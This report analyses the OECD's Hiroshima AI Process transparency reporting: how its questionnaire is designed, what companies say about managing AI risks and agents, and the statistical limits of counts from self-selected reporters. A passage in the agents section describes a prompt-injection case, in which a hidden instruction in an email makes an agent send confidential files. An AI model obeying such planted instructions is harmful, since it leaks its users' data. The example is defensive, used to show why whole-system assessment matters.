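An analyst should treat a count of mentions as a minimum. If 12 of 20 reports mention paying outsiders who find flaws, then at least 12 organisations report doing so, assuming that the readers have excluded plans. The other eight may also do so without mentioning it. An analyst can count absences only if organisations state them. In their handbook, Ema and colleagues tell organisations to write "Not yet implemented" or "Under consideration", preferably with a date for review, rather than leave items blank when a practice is not in place.

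### What version 2.0 makes countable

The OECD's summary of the first year reports that companies asked for more structure, including fixed response options and separate tracks for different roles. Version 2.0 partly meets both requests, as the table shows.

| Change in version 2.0 | What analysts can now count | What they still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of practices to tick | Organisations that report each practice | How often they use it, and how well |
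| Stated role and optional size | Practices among developers, deployers or small firms | Which role an answer refers to, if an organisation has several |
| Questions on AI agents | Agent users that report each type of control | How much freedom the agents have |
| Boxes for delegated cybersecurity | Organisations that leave a task to a supplier | Whether the supplier does it |

The broad question about identifying risks now comes with a list of 17 practices, including internal red-teaming, independent red-teaming, public benchmarks and automated monitoring. Another question covers incentives for disclosure, with separate boxes for paid rewards, legal protection for people who report flaws, and other arrangements. An analyst can count these answers without having to interpret written text.

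The OECD follows many of the lists with written questions. After the list of risk practices, for instance, it asks who has the authority to deploy a system, what evidence they need, and which safeguards must be in place. The OECD explains in its first findings that it intends readers to see both how many organisations report a practice and how they carry it out.

In the handbook by Ema and colleagues, Microsoft's staff had suggested a modular questionnaire for model developers, application developers and deployers. The OECD gives everyone the same form but marks each of the 31 numbered questions with symbols showing which roles it suits. Twenty-two questions are marked for deployers. The other nine, on matters such as the sources of training data and the protection of intellectual property, all offer "not applicable" as an answer.

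The roles help analysts decide which organisations to include in a total, for example by leaving out deployers when they count who documents the sources of training data. However, organisations can tick several roles but answer each question only once. When a company that trains its own models and also uses other companies' products ticks "independent red-teaming", its answer could refer to its own models or to those products.

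Version 1 did not mention AI agents. In Version 2.0, organisations first report whether they develop or deploy agents, which gives the total number that do. They then report which controls they apply: limits on what an agent can do, human oversight, monitoring, or logs of its actions. This is the only list in the questionnaire with a box marked "Not currently implemented", so analysts can count the organisations that report having no such controls.

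The question's definition of agents is broad, since it covers systems that can plan, act "or use tools" autonomously. A chatbot that searches the web might qualify, as would a system that moves money between accounts. Some of the boxes are also broad. The human oversight box covers approval of sensitive actions, routes for escalating problems, and the means to interrupt an agent, so a company that approves every payment by hand and a company with an emergency contact can both tick it.

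### What ticks leave out and what they encourage

In several places, the OECD asks organisations to tick what applies to "any" AI technology they develop or deploy, or to any of their products. A company that isolates the test environment for one system out of fifty can therefore give the same answer as a company that does so for all fifty. The handbook had recommended that organisations state whether they are describing a model, a service or the whole organisation, but version 2.0 has no question about this or about the intended audience. The confusion over scope that the Tokyo interviewees described could easily persist unnoticed when answers look identical.

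Some questions still require a single answer about two things. In one, organisations must choose yes, no or not applicable to report both whether they publish documentation on what their systems can do and whether non-technical readers can understand it. An organisation with thorough documentation that only engineers can follow cannot answer accurately.

A few boxes do not describe safeguards. In the list of measures for lawful use of training data, an organisation can tick that its training is a "non-consumptive use" of the underlying data, or that it cleans and splits data into tokens as part of a "transformative" process. Developers use these terms to argue that training on copyrighted work is legal. An analyst who added up the ticked boxes would count this legal position as protection for authors.

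Even where the form provides boxes to tick, analysts sometimes have to read written answers. In the questions on secure testing and cybersecurity, organisations may skip the lists and describe their approach under "other". Someone who counts only ticks would record such an organisation as having none of the listed measures, however good its description. An unticked box is therefore nearly as ambiguous as a practice that a written answer doesn't mention, except where the form lets an organisation state that it lacks the practice.

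Ticking a box is easy, and leaving it empty in a public report may look bad. A list also shows companies which practices the OECD expects, so a company that would not have mentioned "structured techniques" for exploring a model's behaviour unprompted may decide that something it does is close enough. There is no evidence yet on how often this happens. Analysts could get some idea by checking how many organisations that tick a practice also describe it in their written answers.

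Free text has a similar weakness, because organisations can copy wording from other answers. The handbook's worksheet gives sample answers to each question, based on the reports of April 2025. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2026) has published a Japanese-language guide to joining the reporting framework, which also sets out common points and best practices from the version 1 reports for newcomers. Such help makes reporting easier, especially for small firms, but it may also make the answers more alike than the practices they describe.

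### Flexibility or standard answers

People who favour flexibility point to the variety of organisations that report. A school, a telecommunications company and the developer of a leading AI model face different risks, and Bogen and colleagues acknowledge that one form for all of them may be irrelevant, impossible to complete or misleading. Making them all choose from the same list of answers can produce figures that compare unlike things. Open questions also let companies describe practices that the OECD did not think to list, which matters because the field changes every few months. Companies can also explain their decisions candidly, such as why they tried a safeguard and gave it up.

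Standard answers are easier for readers to use. A customer choosing a supplier or an official drafting a rule can do little with 24 essays that each cover a different subject. Fixed options give everyone the same definition, make gaps visible and allow a company with strong practices to stand out. They can also be easier for companies to complete. According to Bogen and colleagues, some stakeholders thought that flexibility might put organisations off, because someone has to spend time working out what to include and how to present it. Small firms have the least time for this, even though their participation is a common argument for flexibility.

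Both arguments are sound, and their weight depends on the question. Encryption is a fairly settled practice, so asking companies to tick a box if they encrypt their data loses little detail. But there is no agreed way to decide that a model is safe enough to release, and a list of options would mostly record which phrases companies recognise. In version 2.0 the OECD asked for only free text on that question, so anyone who wants a figure will still have to code the answers.

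## What do the reports show about how companies manage AI risks?

In 2025, the organisations that reported to the OECD described several layers of safeguards around their AI systems, and most told users when AI was involved. Few had technical ways to mark AI-generated content. In 2026, most of the organisations that built or used AI agents had specific practices for identifying the risks, but fewer than a third described assessing the whole system around the agent.

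The 2025 findings come from two OECD analyses. *Shaping trustworthy AI* covers the first 19 reports, and the full review, by Karine Perset and Sara Fialho Esposito, covers 20. Most of these findings are the authors' impressions, without counts.

| Practice in 2025 | How common, in the OECD's words |
|---|---|
| Several layers of safeguards | "All" (19 of 19) |
| AI risk included in company-wide risk management, or in a separate AI framework | "Most" |
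| Telling users that they are dealing with AI | "Many" of 19, later "most" of 20 |
| Red-teaming, and AI tools that test other AI | "Many" |
| Letting websites opt out of data collection | "Some" |
| Third-party audits or expert panels | "Some" |
| Publishing updates on incidents | "Several" |
| Watermarks and similar technical marks | "A few major tech companies" |
| Work on the security of artificial general intelligence | "A small number" |

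Only the first row amounts to a count, and its category is so broad that almost any company with a test procedure and some access controls would qualify. The OECD also uses words for quantity loosely. In the third row, it went from "many" to "most" after adding a single report, which can hardly account for the difference.

### Risk identification and testing

Organisations classify risks using existing frameworks, such as the OECD's AI Principles and the EU's AI Act. The OECD found that they combine numerical measures with expert judgement, and that some assess effects on society as a whole while others look at a single application. Larger companies often focus on systemic risks, such as large-scale misuse, while smaller ones often focus on risks in their own sector. For example, a firm selling a medical chatbot would probably worry more about wrong drug doses than about election interference.

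The OECD also judged that larger technology firms have more advanced evaluation methods. This is probably true, since they have more staff and more capable models to test. But the OECD based its judgment on the firms' written answers, and a firm that employs people to write about its testing will usually make a good impression.

Developers of highly capable models have set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they commit in advance to stronger safeguards. For example, a developer might decide that if a model can give a novice real help in making a biological weapon, it will not release the model until it has tightened security and added filters for such requests. The developer then has to test for that ability regularly to know whether a model has crossed the threshold. The OECD does not say in its summary how many organisations set thresholds, and only a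 handful of the 20 train the most capable models.

Many organisations use red-teaming. Some also use purple-teaming, in which the attackers work alongside the staff who defend the system, so the defenders can fix weaknesses as they come up. The OECD noted growing use of AI tools to test other AI systems. One model can write thousands of hostile prompts and another can grade the replies, much faster than any human team. But the models may overlook the same weaknesses.

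Bogen and colleagues found that organisations described red-teaming and safety evaluations in their reports but rarely gave metrics such as error rates or benchmark results. They blame this partly on the questionnaire, because many questions in version 1 asked whether an organisation does something without asking for details.

### Security

A company that uses several layers of safeguards does not need any of them to be perfect. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to help write a computer virus. The developer may have filtered malicious code out of the training data, fine-tuned the model (trained it further) to refuse such requests, and added a separate program that blocks dangerous output. If all of these fail, staff who monitor usage may still notice the account and close it. The OECD found each of these measures in the 2025 reports, along with procedural ones such as secure test environments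 and graduated deployment, in which a company releases a system to a few users before offering it to everyone.

Widely used cybersecurity practices include penetration tests, in which a company has someone try to break into its systems, and zero-trust architecture, which checks every request for access, even from inside the company's network. To protect privacy, organisations encrypt data and try to collect less of it. The OECD calls secure test environments and robust cybersecurity "standard" among the first 19 organisations, and says their practices often follow international or American standards.

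Many of the security measures companies report are ordinary IT security that a bank or hospital would also need. According to NEC's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the Japanese technology company scans its internet-facing servers for weaknesses four times a year, reviews its security measures at a twice-yearly meeting, and watches for signs that an insider is leaking information. The OECD also asked an AI-specific question, about how companies limit access to the weights of unreleased models. NEC answered that each business owner decides which information is important and manages it strictly, but did not mention weights.

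Answers on privacy were often just as general. Bogen and colleagues found that companies tended to say they have privacy policies but wrote little about how they hide personal details in training data or stop a model from revealing what users have typed. On copyright, some organisations let websites opt out of having their content collected.

### Disclosure to users and customers

How much a company publishes depends largely on its customers. The OECD found that companies with consumer products frequently publish model cards and other reports, while companies that sell to other businesses tend to inform their clients privately, often through contracts. NEC, which sells mainly to businesses, explains its systems to each customer and does not disclose the content, scope or frequency of what it shares. Anthropic publishes a model or system card, or an addendum to one, with every model release,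 according to its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025).

A lack of public documents is weak evidence that a business supplier is secretive, because the supplier may tell its clients a good deal. But people outside the contract don't get that information. If an employer buys a tool that ranks job applicants, the supplier may explain the tool's limits fully to the employer and tell the applicants nothing about them.

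Companies also differ in what they disclose about training data. Developers of some open-weight models, which anyone can download, document their data thoroughly. Other companies disclose less, especially those that supply businesses. NEC does not normally disclose the data but gives customers information on request. Anthropic refers readers to its website. Version 2.0 of the OECD's form has separate boxes for public documentation and protected information sharing, so analysts can now count how many organisations tell the public about their data and how many tell only selected partners.

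Organisations commonly work with universities and governments on managing AI risks. The OECD found that they have less developed contact with civil society groups, which often speak for the people an AI system affects.

### Governance and incidents

Most organisations either include AI in their existing risk management or have a separate framework for it. The OECD mentions dedicated teams, specialised committees and, in some cases, board oversight. At NEC, the chief risk officer, other executives and AI experts from several departments help to identify AI risks. NEC also reports that it updated its rules on image generation because it saw a higher risk of copyright infringement than with text. An example like this is more informative than a statement that a company regularly reviews its policies, because it shows that a review led to a change.

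Anthropic is most specific about staff training. All its employees receive security and privacy training when they join and every year afterwards. New staff also learn about the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links its safeguards to the capabilities of its models.

The reports have less on who is responsible when something goes wrong. Bogen and colleagues found that the accountability questions drew little information about how companies assign and enforce responsibility. In version 2.0, the OECD asks directly which roles or bodies have final accountability for decisions about AI risk.

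On incidents, the OECD saw "a greater willingness to share lessons from failures". Some companies publish updates, and some exchange information about threats with each other. Companies can mean very different things by sharing, as the reports by NEC and Anthropic show. NEC reports problems to the customer who has the system and states that it does not share them publicly. Anthropic is a founding member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and has signed an agreement there to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability. That agreement does not make the information public, although Anthropic also refers readers to a web page on the subject.

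An analyst who counted both companies as sharing information about incidents would be grouping a supplier's duty to its customers with cooperation among competitors. Version 2.0 has separate boxes for sharing publicly, through partnerships and with regulators, which should prevent some of this confusion.

### Labels for AI-generated content

Most organisations tell people that they are using AI, through policies or product design. Anthropic does this in its marketing, at sign-up, in its terms of service and through reminders during conversations that its model can make mistakes. NEC refers to the licence agreement for each model and system, which users are much less likely to read.

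A notice helps the person who is using the product. It does not help someone who comes across an AI-generated picture a week later on another website, so the information has to travel with the picture. Companies have several techniques for this:

- A watermark is a pattern in the content itself, often one that only software can detect.
- A cryptographic signature lets software check who signed a file and whether anyone has altered it since.
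- Content credentials are a record of a file's origin and editing that accompanies the file.

None of these tools is foolproof. A screenshot, for example, usually doesn't keep the content credentials. The OECD found that larger firms were piloting such tools in 2025 but that adoption remained limited. Several organisations were helping to write standards, including through C2PA, an industry coalition that develops a common format for content credentials.

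Readers of individual reports can easily overlook this gap. In version 1, the OECD asked whether organisations use labels, watermarks or tools to detect AI-generated content. NEC answered that most of its customers are businesses and that it assumes they have received an explanation of the content in advance. It then repeated word for word an answer about risk management standards from another part of its report. Anthropic referred to its website. Neither company said in its answer whether it uses watermarks.

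The OECD now asks for a yes or no answer, followed by boxes for visible labels, hidden information, detection tools and industry standards. Organisations can optionally report whether they have tested their marks against removal or tampering.

### Safety research

The OECD concluded in 2025 that investment in AI safety is growing. Organisations described work on cybersecurity, bias, fairness and interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its output). They do this work in their own laboratories, through open-source tools, and with universities, governments and civil society groups.

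The reports provide little evidence that investment is growing. The OECD asked how organisations advance research and investment, but not how much they spend or spent the year before. A company can list as many projects after halving its budget as after doubling it. When the OECD (2025) announced the review, it also wrote of "increasingly sophisticated methods" for reducing risks, although it had only one round of reports. Version 2.0 has boxes for areas of research and a space to describe the main initiatives, but organisations still do not have to report how much they spend.

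Organisations also listed projects with a public benefit, such as AI that helps diagnose tuberculosis, lessons in digital skills, and data infrastructure that runs on renewable energy. These answers show what companies are proud of, but they are less useful as evidence of priorities, because a company can give its best examples without saying how small a part of its work they are.

### AI agents

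The OECD's figures on agents begin with version 2.0. Unlike most of the 2025 findings, these are counts.

| Finding in 2026 | Count | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Builds or deploys agents | 26 of 31 (84%) | A question with fixed answers |
| Has specific practices for identifying agent risks | 20 of 26 (77%) | A tick-box with space for details |
| Describes how it covers agents in risk management across a system's life | 16 of 26 (62%) | Probably written answers |
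| Assesses the whole system around the agent | 8 of 26 (31%) | Written answers |

The 26 organisations that use agents differ widely. The OECD found that their use ranges from a handful of internal research agents to agents in thousands of product releases. Uses include customer service, legal research, healthcare and online marketplaces. Each organisation has the same weight in the count.

Six of the 26 organisations did not report specific practices for identifying agent risks. They may treat agents like any other AI system, which could be reasonable for an agent that only searches a library of documents but much less reasonable for one that can spend money. The figures imply that at least four of the 20 organisations with such practices did not describe how they manage agents across a system's life. They may manage agents this way without reporting it, because the form has no box for this,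 only an invitation to distinguish agents from other systems in a general account of risk management.

The most demanding practice is to assess the whole system. The OECD puts eight organisations in this group. Besides the model and its tools and data, they examine the agent's memory, its links to other systems, and the work processes and wider setting in which they use it.

For example, a company might give an agent access to its employees' email, at first only to read messages and later also to send replies. A test of the model alone would give the same result both times, because the model has not changed. But once the agent can send replies, a stranger could hide an instruction in an incoming message that makes the agent reply with confidential files. To find that risk, someone has to examine the whole route from incoming message to reply.

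Organisations assess AI risks in several ways, according to the OECD. Some use system-level threat modelling, in which staff work out who might attack a system and how. Others review the system's architecture or analyse the workflow that an AI agent is part of. One firm with fewer than ten employees looks at which connectors and tools each AI product can reach, "and what it could do without human action". A firm that small is unlikely to have the means to test a large model thoroughly, but it can still decide what the model has access to.

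Eight is probably a minimum, since the figure comes from written answers.

The controls that organisations can tick for running agents serve different purposes. For example, a log cannot prevent a wrong payment, but it may be needed to find out why the agent made it. A company that keeps only logs still counts as having controls.

The ability to interrupt an agent appears twice on the form, under human oversight and under emergency controls. The emergency controls also include overriding an agent's permission to use a tool and withdrawing its authority to act. Readers can use this overlap to check a report for consistency. If a company ticks the box for emergency controls but not the one for human oversight, it may have misread one of the questions.

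Other boxes cover the risks from agents that interact with each other, and whether an organisation tells users when a system acts on their behalf, for example by making a purchase or sending a message. The OECD does not ask in these questions how long an agent may work unsupervised or how much it may spend. Readers could judge an agent's autonomy better from such figures than from a list of controls. *Agentic AI in Organisations*, a separate OECD study that draws on interviews with practitioners, covers the practical difficulties of autonomy and oversight.

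### How reports differ by type of company

Bogen and colleagues compared the 24 reports they had from 2025 by type of company. Their descriptions are also impressions, because they did not count how many reports fit each one.

Developers of foundation models, the large models on which other companies build their products, took two approaches. Some wrote at length about governance but relied heavily on documents they had published themselves and stayed vague about how their policies work in practice. Others gave short, uniform answers with links. Bogen and colleagues find it paradoxical that companies that face intense scrutiny and have the capacity to answer in detail may end up giving less detail. Page counts support this only in part. Bogen and colleagues' appendix lists 10 pages for Anthropic's report, but 28 for Google's and 30 for OpenAI's.

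Enterprise technology companies, which sell software and services to other organisations, wrote detailed and technical reports. They described dedicated AI safety teams, automated testing and compliance with several sets of standards. Many corporate customers ask their suppliers similar questions before signing a contract, so these companies may have had much of the material ready.

Telecommunications operators and IT services firms mostly managed AI risks through their existing ethics committees, security rules and legal reviews. Bogen and colleagues found these companies' reports methodical but saw little discussion of problems specific to AI, such as the risks of the most advanced models. That may be reasonable, since a telephone company that uses a bought-in model to answer customers' questions has less reason to test whether the model could help someone build a weapon. It does have reason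 to check whether the model gives false prices, which a general security review might not catch.

Some small developers wrote reports that resembled audits and cited many standards, apparently to look more mature than their size would suggest. Others mixed real information with advertising. Small firms also have trouble answering questions about data and models, because often it is a supplier that has the answers. A company that builds a niche application on another company's model may not know what data the model was trained on.

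Some reports do not describe the organisation's own AI systems. Data Privacy and AI, a German consultancy with fewer than ten employees, used its report to outline how it advises clients. An analyst who counted its recommendations as practices would be mixing advice with what companies actually do.

Bogen and colleagues also found that larger firms tended to rely more on links, while smaller ones explained more in the report itself. Larger firms usually have more public documents to link to. So the text of a small firm's report may contain more information than a leading developer's, even if the developer has published far more overall.

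### Anthropic and NEC on the same questions

Anthropic and NEC answered the same question very differently in the reports they filed in April 2025. Both companies filed again in 2026, under version 2.0.

| Question in version 1, shortened | Anthropic | NEC |
|---|---|---|
| How do you classify risks? | Refers to its website | By how data flows through a system's life, with entries in a company-wide risk list where necessary |
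| How do you test whether a system is fit to leave development? | Refers to its website | Vulnerability checks and penetration tests, depending on the security level |
| Do you use incident reports to identify risks? | Yes | Yes |
| Do you have incentives for reporting flaws? | Refers to its website for programmes such as bug bounties | No |
| Do you have a programme to detect insider threats? | Refers to its website | Yes, with alerts for unusual behaviour |

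Of Anthropic's 39 answers, 33 are references to other pages, mostly in a part of its website called the Transparency Hub. An analyst who read only the reports would record that NEC uses red-teaming and would find no evidence either way for Anthropic. This does not mean that Anthropic tests its models less than NEC does, and the linked pages may well contain more about testing than NEC has made public.

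The OECD found that all of the first 19 organisations had layered safeguards, but it is unclear how it established this for Anthropic, which answered every question under risk management and security with a reference. The OECD must have either read the linked pages or assumed that they describe such safeguards.

NEC wrote out its answers, but they also need careful reading. Under red-teaming, it describes checks for software vulnerabilities and penetration tests by its internal security teams, which developers are "required/recommended" to use depending on the security level. It also uses a standard score for the severity of software flaws before shipping a product. These checks are useful, but many AI developers use "red-teaming" to mean testing whether a chatbot can be talked into giving dangerous advice, which these checks would not show. NEC describes an AI-specific test under a different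 question, on data quality. It has built its own dataset for detecting bias and uses it to inspect AI systems before shipment.

NEC uses the word "external" more broadly than most readers would. Under "independent external testing", it explains that an in-house team or specialists from another company in the NEC group can carry out a penetration test, provided that they are separate from the project. In a later answer, NEC adds that its generative AI undergoes external security assessments, but the assessor may be an independent firm or, again, another company in the group.

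NEC's clearest answer is that it has no incentive programme for disclosing vulnerabilities. This does not make the company look good, but an analyst can count it without interpretation. Version 2.0 should make answers about external testing clearer, because it separates internal red-teaming from "independent third-party red teaming". But the OECD does not define "independent" there, so a company in NEC's position could still tick the third-party box for a test by a sister company.

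## Do the figures describe the industry, and can they show change?

The OECD found that 77% of organisations with AI agents have specific practices for identifying agent risks. This figure is exact for the 26 organisations it counted, but it is a poor estimate for the industry because those organisations chose to report. It also cannot show a trend, because the OECD changed the questions between 2025 and 2026 and many participants changed too.

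### Who reports

The OECD's public list includes 35 reports from 2026. Of these, 16 came from organisations that had also reported in 2025 and 19 from newcomers. Another nine organisations reported only in 2025, so 44 have taken part.

| | 2025 | 2026, to 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Other countries | 7 | 6 |
| **All reports** | **25** | **35** |

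A country's share of the reports may reflect its diplomacy more than the size of its AI industry, because governments probably did much of the recruiting in their own countries. Japan, which started the Hiroshima process, had the most reports in 2025. The French reports all arrived in the year France held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch of version 2.0. No organisation from Italy or the United Kingdom has reported, though both are G7 members.

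Bogen and colleagues classed 18 of the first 24 organizations to report as large (at least 250 employees), three as medium-sized and three as micro-enterprises (fewer than ten). None had 10 to 49 employees.

The OECD's 2025 review covered the first 20 of that year's 25 organisations. Fourteen of those 20 are among the 31 organisations in the 2026 analyses, which leave out the four reports from November. The other 17 of the 31, more than half, were not in the 2025 review.

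### Pledges and filings

When the OECD launched version 2.0 in May 2026, it named 55 organisations that had pledged to complete it. By the end of November, 20 of them had a report on the public list. Google appears to have pledged and filed as well, which would make the count 21 of 56.

Organisations that had reported before were much more likely to follow through on their pledges. Ten of the 15 named organisations that had reported in 2025 filed again, while ten of the 40 newcomers filed a report. The 30 newcomers that have not filed include the French model developer Mistral AI, the IT services companies Capgemini and Sopra Steria, and the online retailer Zalando. They have until 15 January 2027 to file in time for the next review. However, all four reports that appeared in November came from organisations that had not pledged.

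In 2025, pledges were a better guide to which companies would report. All 13 companies that the OECD named at the February launch reported that year, 12 of them by the end of April and Amazon in October. These were mostly large companies with staff who could fill in the questionnaire. Many of the 2026 pledgers are start-ups, which can pledge easily but may not have the staff time to report.

Fourteen organisations, including Anthropic, Hitachi and NTT, also reported in 2026 without pledging. Bogen and colleagues found that even among the 17 organisations on the task force that helped to develop the questionnaire, fewer than half had submitted a report. An official who wants to know how far the scheme has spread should therefore count reports rather than pledges.

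### Which developers are missing

To find out who is absent, one needs a list of developers from somewhere else. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has supervised 11 large developers of foundation models that operate in Britain. The law firm Burges Salmon's *Ten AI Giants, One Regulator And A Lesson For Everyone Else* (2026) names them, and the OECD's list shows which have reported:

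- Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI reported in both years.
- Amazon reported only in 2025, and Cohere only in 2026.
- Apple, DeepSeek, Meta, Stability AI and xAI have never reported.

The eligibility rules do not explain the absence of Apple, Meta and xAI, which are American, or of Stability AI, which is British. DeepSeek appears to be ineligible because it is based in China, which belongs to neither the OECD nor the Global Partnership on AI.

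The lack of Chinese reports could affect the figures considerably. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released since 2021 by nine leading Chinese developers, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. It found published safety-test results for 31 of the models and no safety disclosure for 813. The companies may have tested their models privately, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. Still, a survey that included these nine companies might find much less disclosure than the OECD did.

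A company's absence from the list is weak evidence about its practices. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose, placed Meta in the middle of its ranking. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which have all reported to the OECD, were there too. And after scrutiny by the British regulator, ten of the 11 developers made or promised changes to their data protection, including all six that have reported to the OECD. (The regulator paused its talks with the eleventh, xAI, when it opened a formal investigation.)

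The reports cover a far smaller share of deployers. The OECD estimates that 20% of firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, and 52% of those with at least 250, according to IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026). In a country with 100,000 firms of ten or more employees, 20% would be 20,000 firms, while the OECD has reports from 44 organisations in all countries combined.

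Whether the figures describe the industry depends on what "the industry" means. Most of the best-known American developers of advanced models submitted reports, and anyone who wants to know what those companies disclose can read them. Of the much larger number of businesses that use AI, only a few volunteered reports. The OECD nevertheless presents the reports as insights into "the organisations developing and using the most advanced AI systems", which suggests wider coverage than 31 reports can provide.

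### A school and a frontier laboratory each count once

The OECD's totals give Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea the same weight as OpenAI. The school has between 50 and 249 employees, according to the appendix by Bogen and colleagues.

Weighting every organisation equally is appropriate for counting how many organisations have a practice, but it can badly mislead anyone who wants to know how well AI users are protected. Suppose 26 organisations use agents, and only the five largest model developers among them lack a certain safeguard. The published share with the safeguard would be 81%, although most agent users might be using an agent from one of those five.

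Weighting by revenue or number of users would let one or two companies decide every result. Separate figures for developers and deployers would be more useful, but the groups would be small. With five large developers, a single company would move the share by 20 percentage points.

### What a confidence interval covers

The 77% figure has no sampling error as a description of the 26 organisations that use agents. It becomes uncertain when someone uses it to estimate the share among all organisations with agents.

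Statisticians usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval. If they drew many random samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. For small samples, the Wilson interval works well:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share (20 ÷ 26 = 0.769), n is the number of organisations (26), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval is (0.843 ± 0.178) ÷ 1.148, or 58% to 89%. For the eight organisations (31%) that assess the whole system around an agent, the interval is about 17% to 50%.

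These ranges are wide, but they still understate the uncertainty. The 26 organisations volunteered, and some probably joined because the same government or trade body encouraged them. The formula assumes a random sample, in which every organisation with agents had the same chance of inclusion and one organisation's inclusion did not affect another's.

Suppose 1,000 organisations use agents and 400 of them (40%) have practices for identifying agent risks. Suppose also that 5% of those 400 report to the OECD, compared with 1% of the other 600, because organisations with something to show are keener to report. The OECD then receives 20 reports from organisations with such practices and six from organisations without them. This matches the real result of 20 out of 26 (77%), but the true share in this example is 40%, far below the bottom of the interval.

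More reports would not correct the estimate if organisations kept volunteering in the same pattern. With ten times as many reports in every group, the OECD would count 200 of 260, which is still 77%. The interval would narrow to between 71% and 82%, but the estimate would be just as far from the true figure.

Nobody can correct for the real reporting rates, because they are unknown. The figures probably overstate how common most safeguards are, since a company with no safeguards has little reason to publish that fact. But some careful companies may not report because they already publish detailed documents elsewhere, or because their lawyers are cautious.

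### What a random sample can show

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing which companies to study. They took the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and a random 100 from those ranked 101 to 1,000. They searched the companies' annual reports and other public documents for acknowledgements of 24 AI risks. A language model did the first classification, and people reviewed every result.

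Of the 100 largest companies, 32% did not acknowledge any of the risks. For the largest 1,000, the estimate was 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 54% to 70%. A random sample of 100 companies represented the other 900, so each sampled company stood for nine. The overall estimate therefore implies that about 65 of the 100 sampled companies acknowledged none of the risks.

The OECD's reports could not have produced such a figure. An organisation that fills in a questionnaire on managing AI risks has practically acknowledged them already, so the share of organisations on the OECD's list that acknowledge them would be close to 100%.

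The sample includes only listed companies, so it misses several leading model developers that were privately owned. Saeri and colleagues also measured whether companies mention risks, which is much easier than having safeguards, and a company may manage a risk without mentioning it. Their method would still suit the OECD. The Secretariat could draw a random sample of companies in a few countries, invite each one to report, and publish the share that refused. Refusals would still bias the results, but readers would know how many there were.

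### Why 2025 and 2026 are hard to compare

A single round of reports cannot show a trend, but after the first round the OECD wrote that transparency was "becoming a norm, not an exception". Nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had not reported again by November 2026.

Other evidence does not show a steady rise either. The average score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. But companies that prepare their own transparency reports for the index score considerably higher, so the average may change with the effort companies put into these reports, even if their handling of risk stays the same.

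The OECD's figures can change for a similar reason. In the invented example below, no organisation adopts or abandons a practice between the two years.

| Group | Organisations with the practice | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All 25 that reported in 2025 | 15 | 60% |
| The 16 that reported again in 2026 | 12 | 75% |
| All 31 in the 2026 analyses, including 15 newcomers | 15 | 48% |

Only three of the nine organisations that dropped out had the practice, so the share rises to 75% among those that remained. Three of the 15 newcomers have it, which lowers the overall share to 48%. An analyst could report progress or decline, depending on which groups they compared.

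Newcomers could easily have this effect in the real data, since the OECD is now recruiting smaller firms and deployers. If the share of organisations that watermark their content falls, the most likely explanation may be that more of the reporting organisations produce no content to watermark.

### How far the dropouts matter

An analyst can limit the error caused by dropouts without guessing why they left. In the table's example, 12 of the 16 organisations that reported again have a practice in 2026, but the analyst doesn't know whether the nine that dropped out have it now.

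- If none of the nine has it, the share among all 25 is 12 ÷ 25 = 48%.
- If all nine have it, the share is 21 ÷ 25 = 84%.

The true share must lie between these bounds if the 16 answered accurately. If 60% of the 25 had the practice in 2025, the share may have risen or fallen since, and the 75% among the returning organisations is not enough to tell which.

The range is 36 percentage points wide because 36% of the original group is missing. Each missing organisation that reports again narrows it by four points. Five of the nine pledged in May to do so, and if all five report by January, the range will shrink to 16 points. The Secretariat could therefore improve its evidence on change more by persuading a few earlier participants to report again than by recruiting dozens of new ones.

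These bounds apply only to the 25 organisations of 2025. They reveal nothing about companies that never reported.

### When a new question looks like new behaviour

For example, until October 2025 the US Census Bureau asked businesses whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", and about 10% said yes. In November it began to ask about use in any business function, and the figure jumped to 17%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) explains that the jump came from the new wording, because many businesses were already using AI for marketing, administration or finance, which the old question did not cover.

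The OECD changed far more than one phrase in its questionnaire. In 2025 a company had to mention independent red-teaming unprompted, while in 2026 it could tick a box. A company that ticks the box but left the practice out of its first report may have started red-teaming in between, or may only have needed reminding. For AI agents, there is no earlier figure to compare.

Some comparisons across the two versions are still possible. Both include questions about labels and watermarks, for example. An analyst could read the two reports from each of the 16 returning organisations and look for explicit statements that a practice began or ended. This would take a few days at most and be more reliable than comparing published percentages.

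### Following the same organisations

Repeating some questions word for word, and comparing only organisations that answered them both times, would prevent changes in wording or in who responded from being mistaken for changes in reported practices. Bogen and colleagues recommend a stable core of questions, with other modules that the OECD can update as technology changes. If the OECD has to reword a core question, it could include both versions for one year to measure how much the wording affects the answers.

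The comparison should track individual answers as well as totals. Suppose the 16 returning organisations answer the same question twice, with these results:

| | Yes in the second year | No in the second year |
|---|---|---|
| Yes in the first year | 8 | 1 |
| No in the first year | 5 | 2 |

The share of organisations that report the practice rose from nine of 16 (56%) to 13 of 16 (81%), but this is at best suggestive of a real shift, because only six organisations changed their answer. Five started reporting the practice and one stopped. If each change were as random as a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. If all six had started reporting it, the probability would be about 3%, and the evidence for a real shift would be much stronger.

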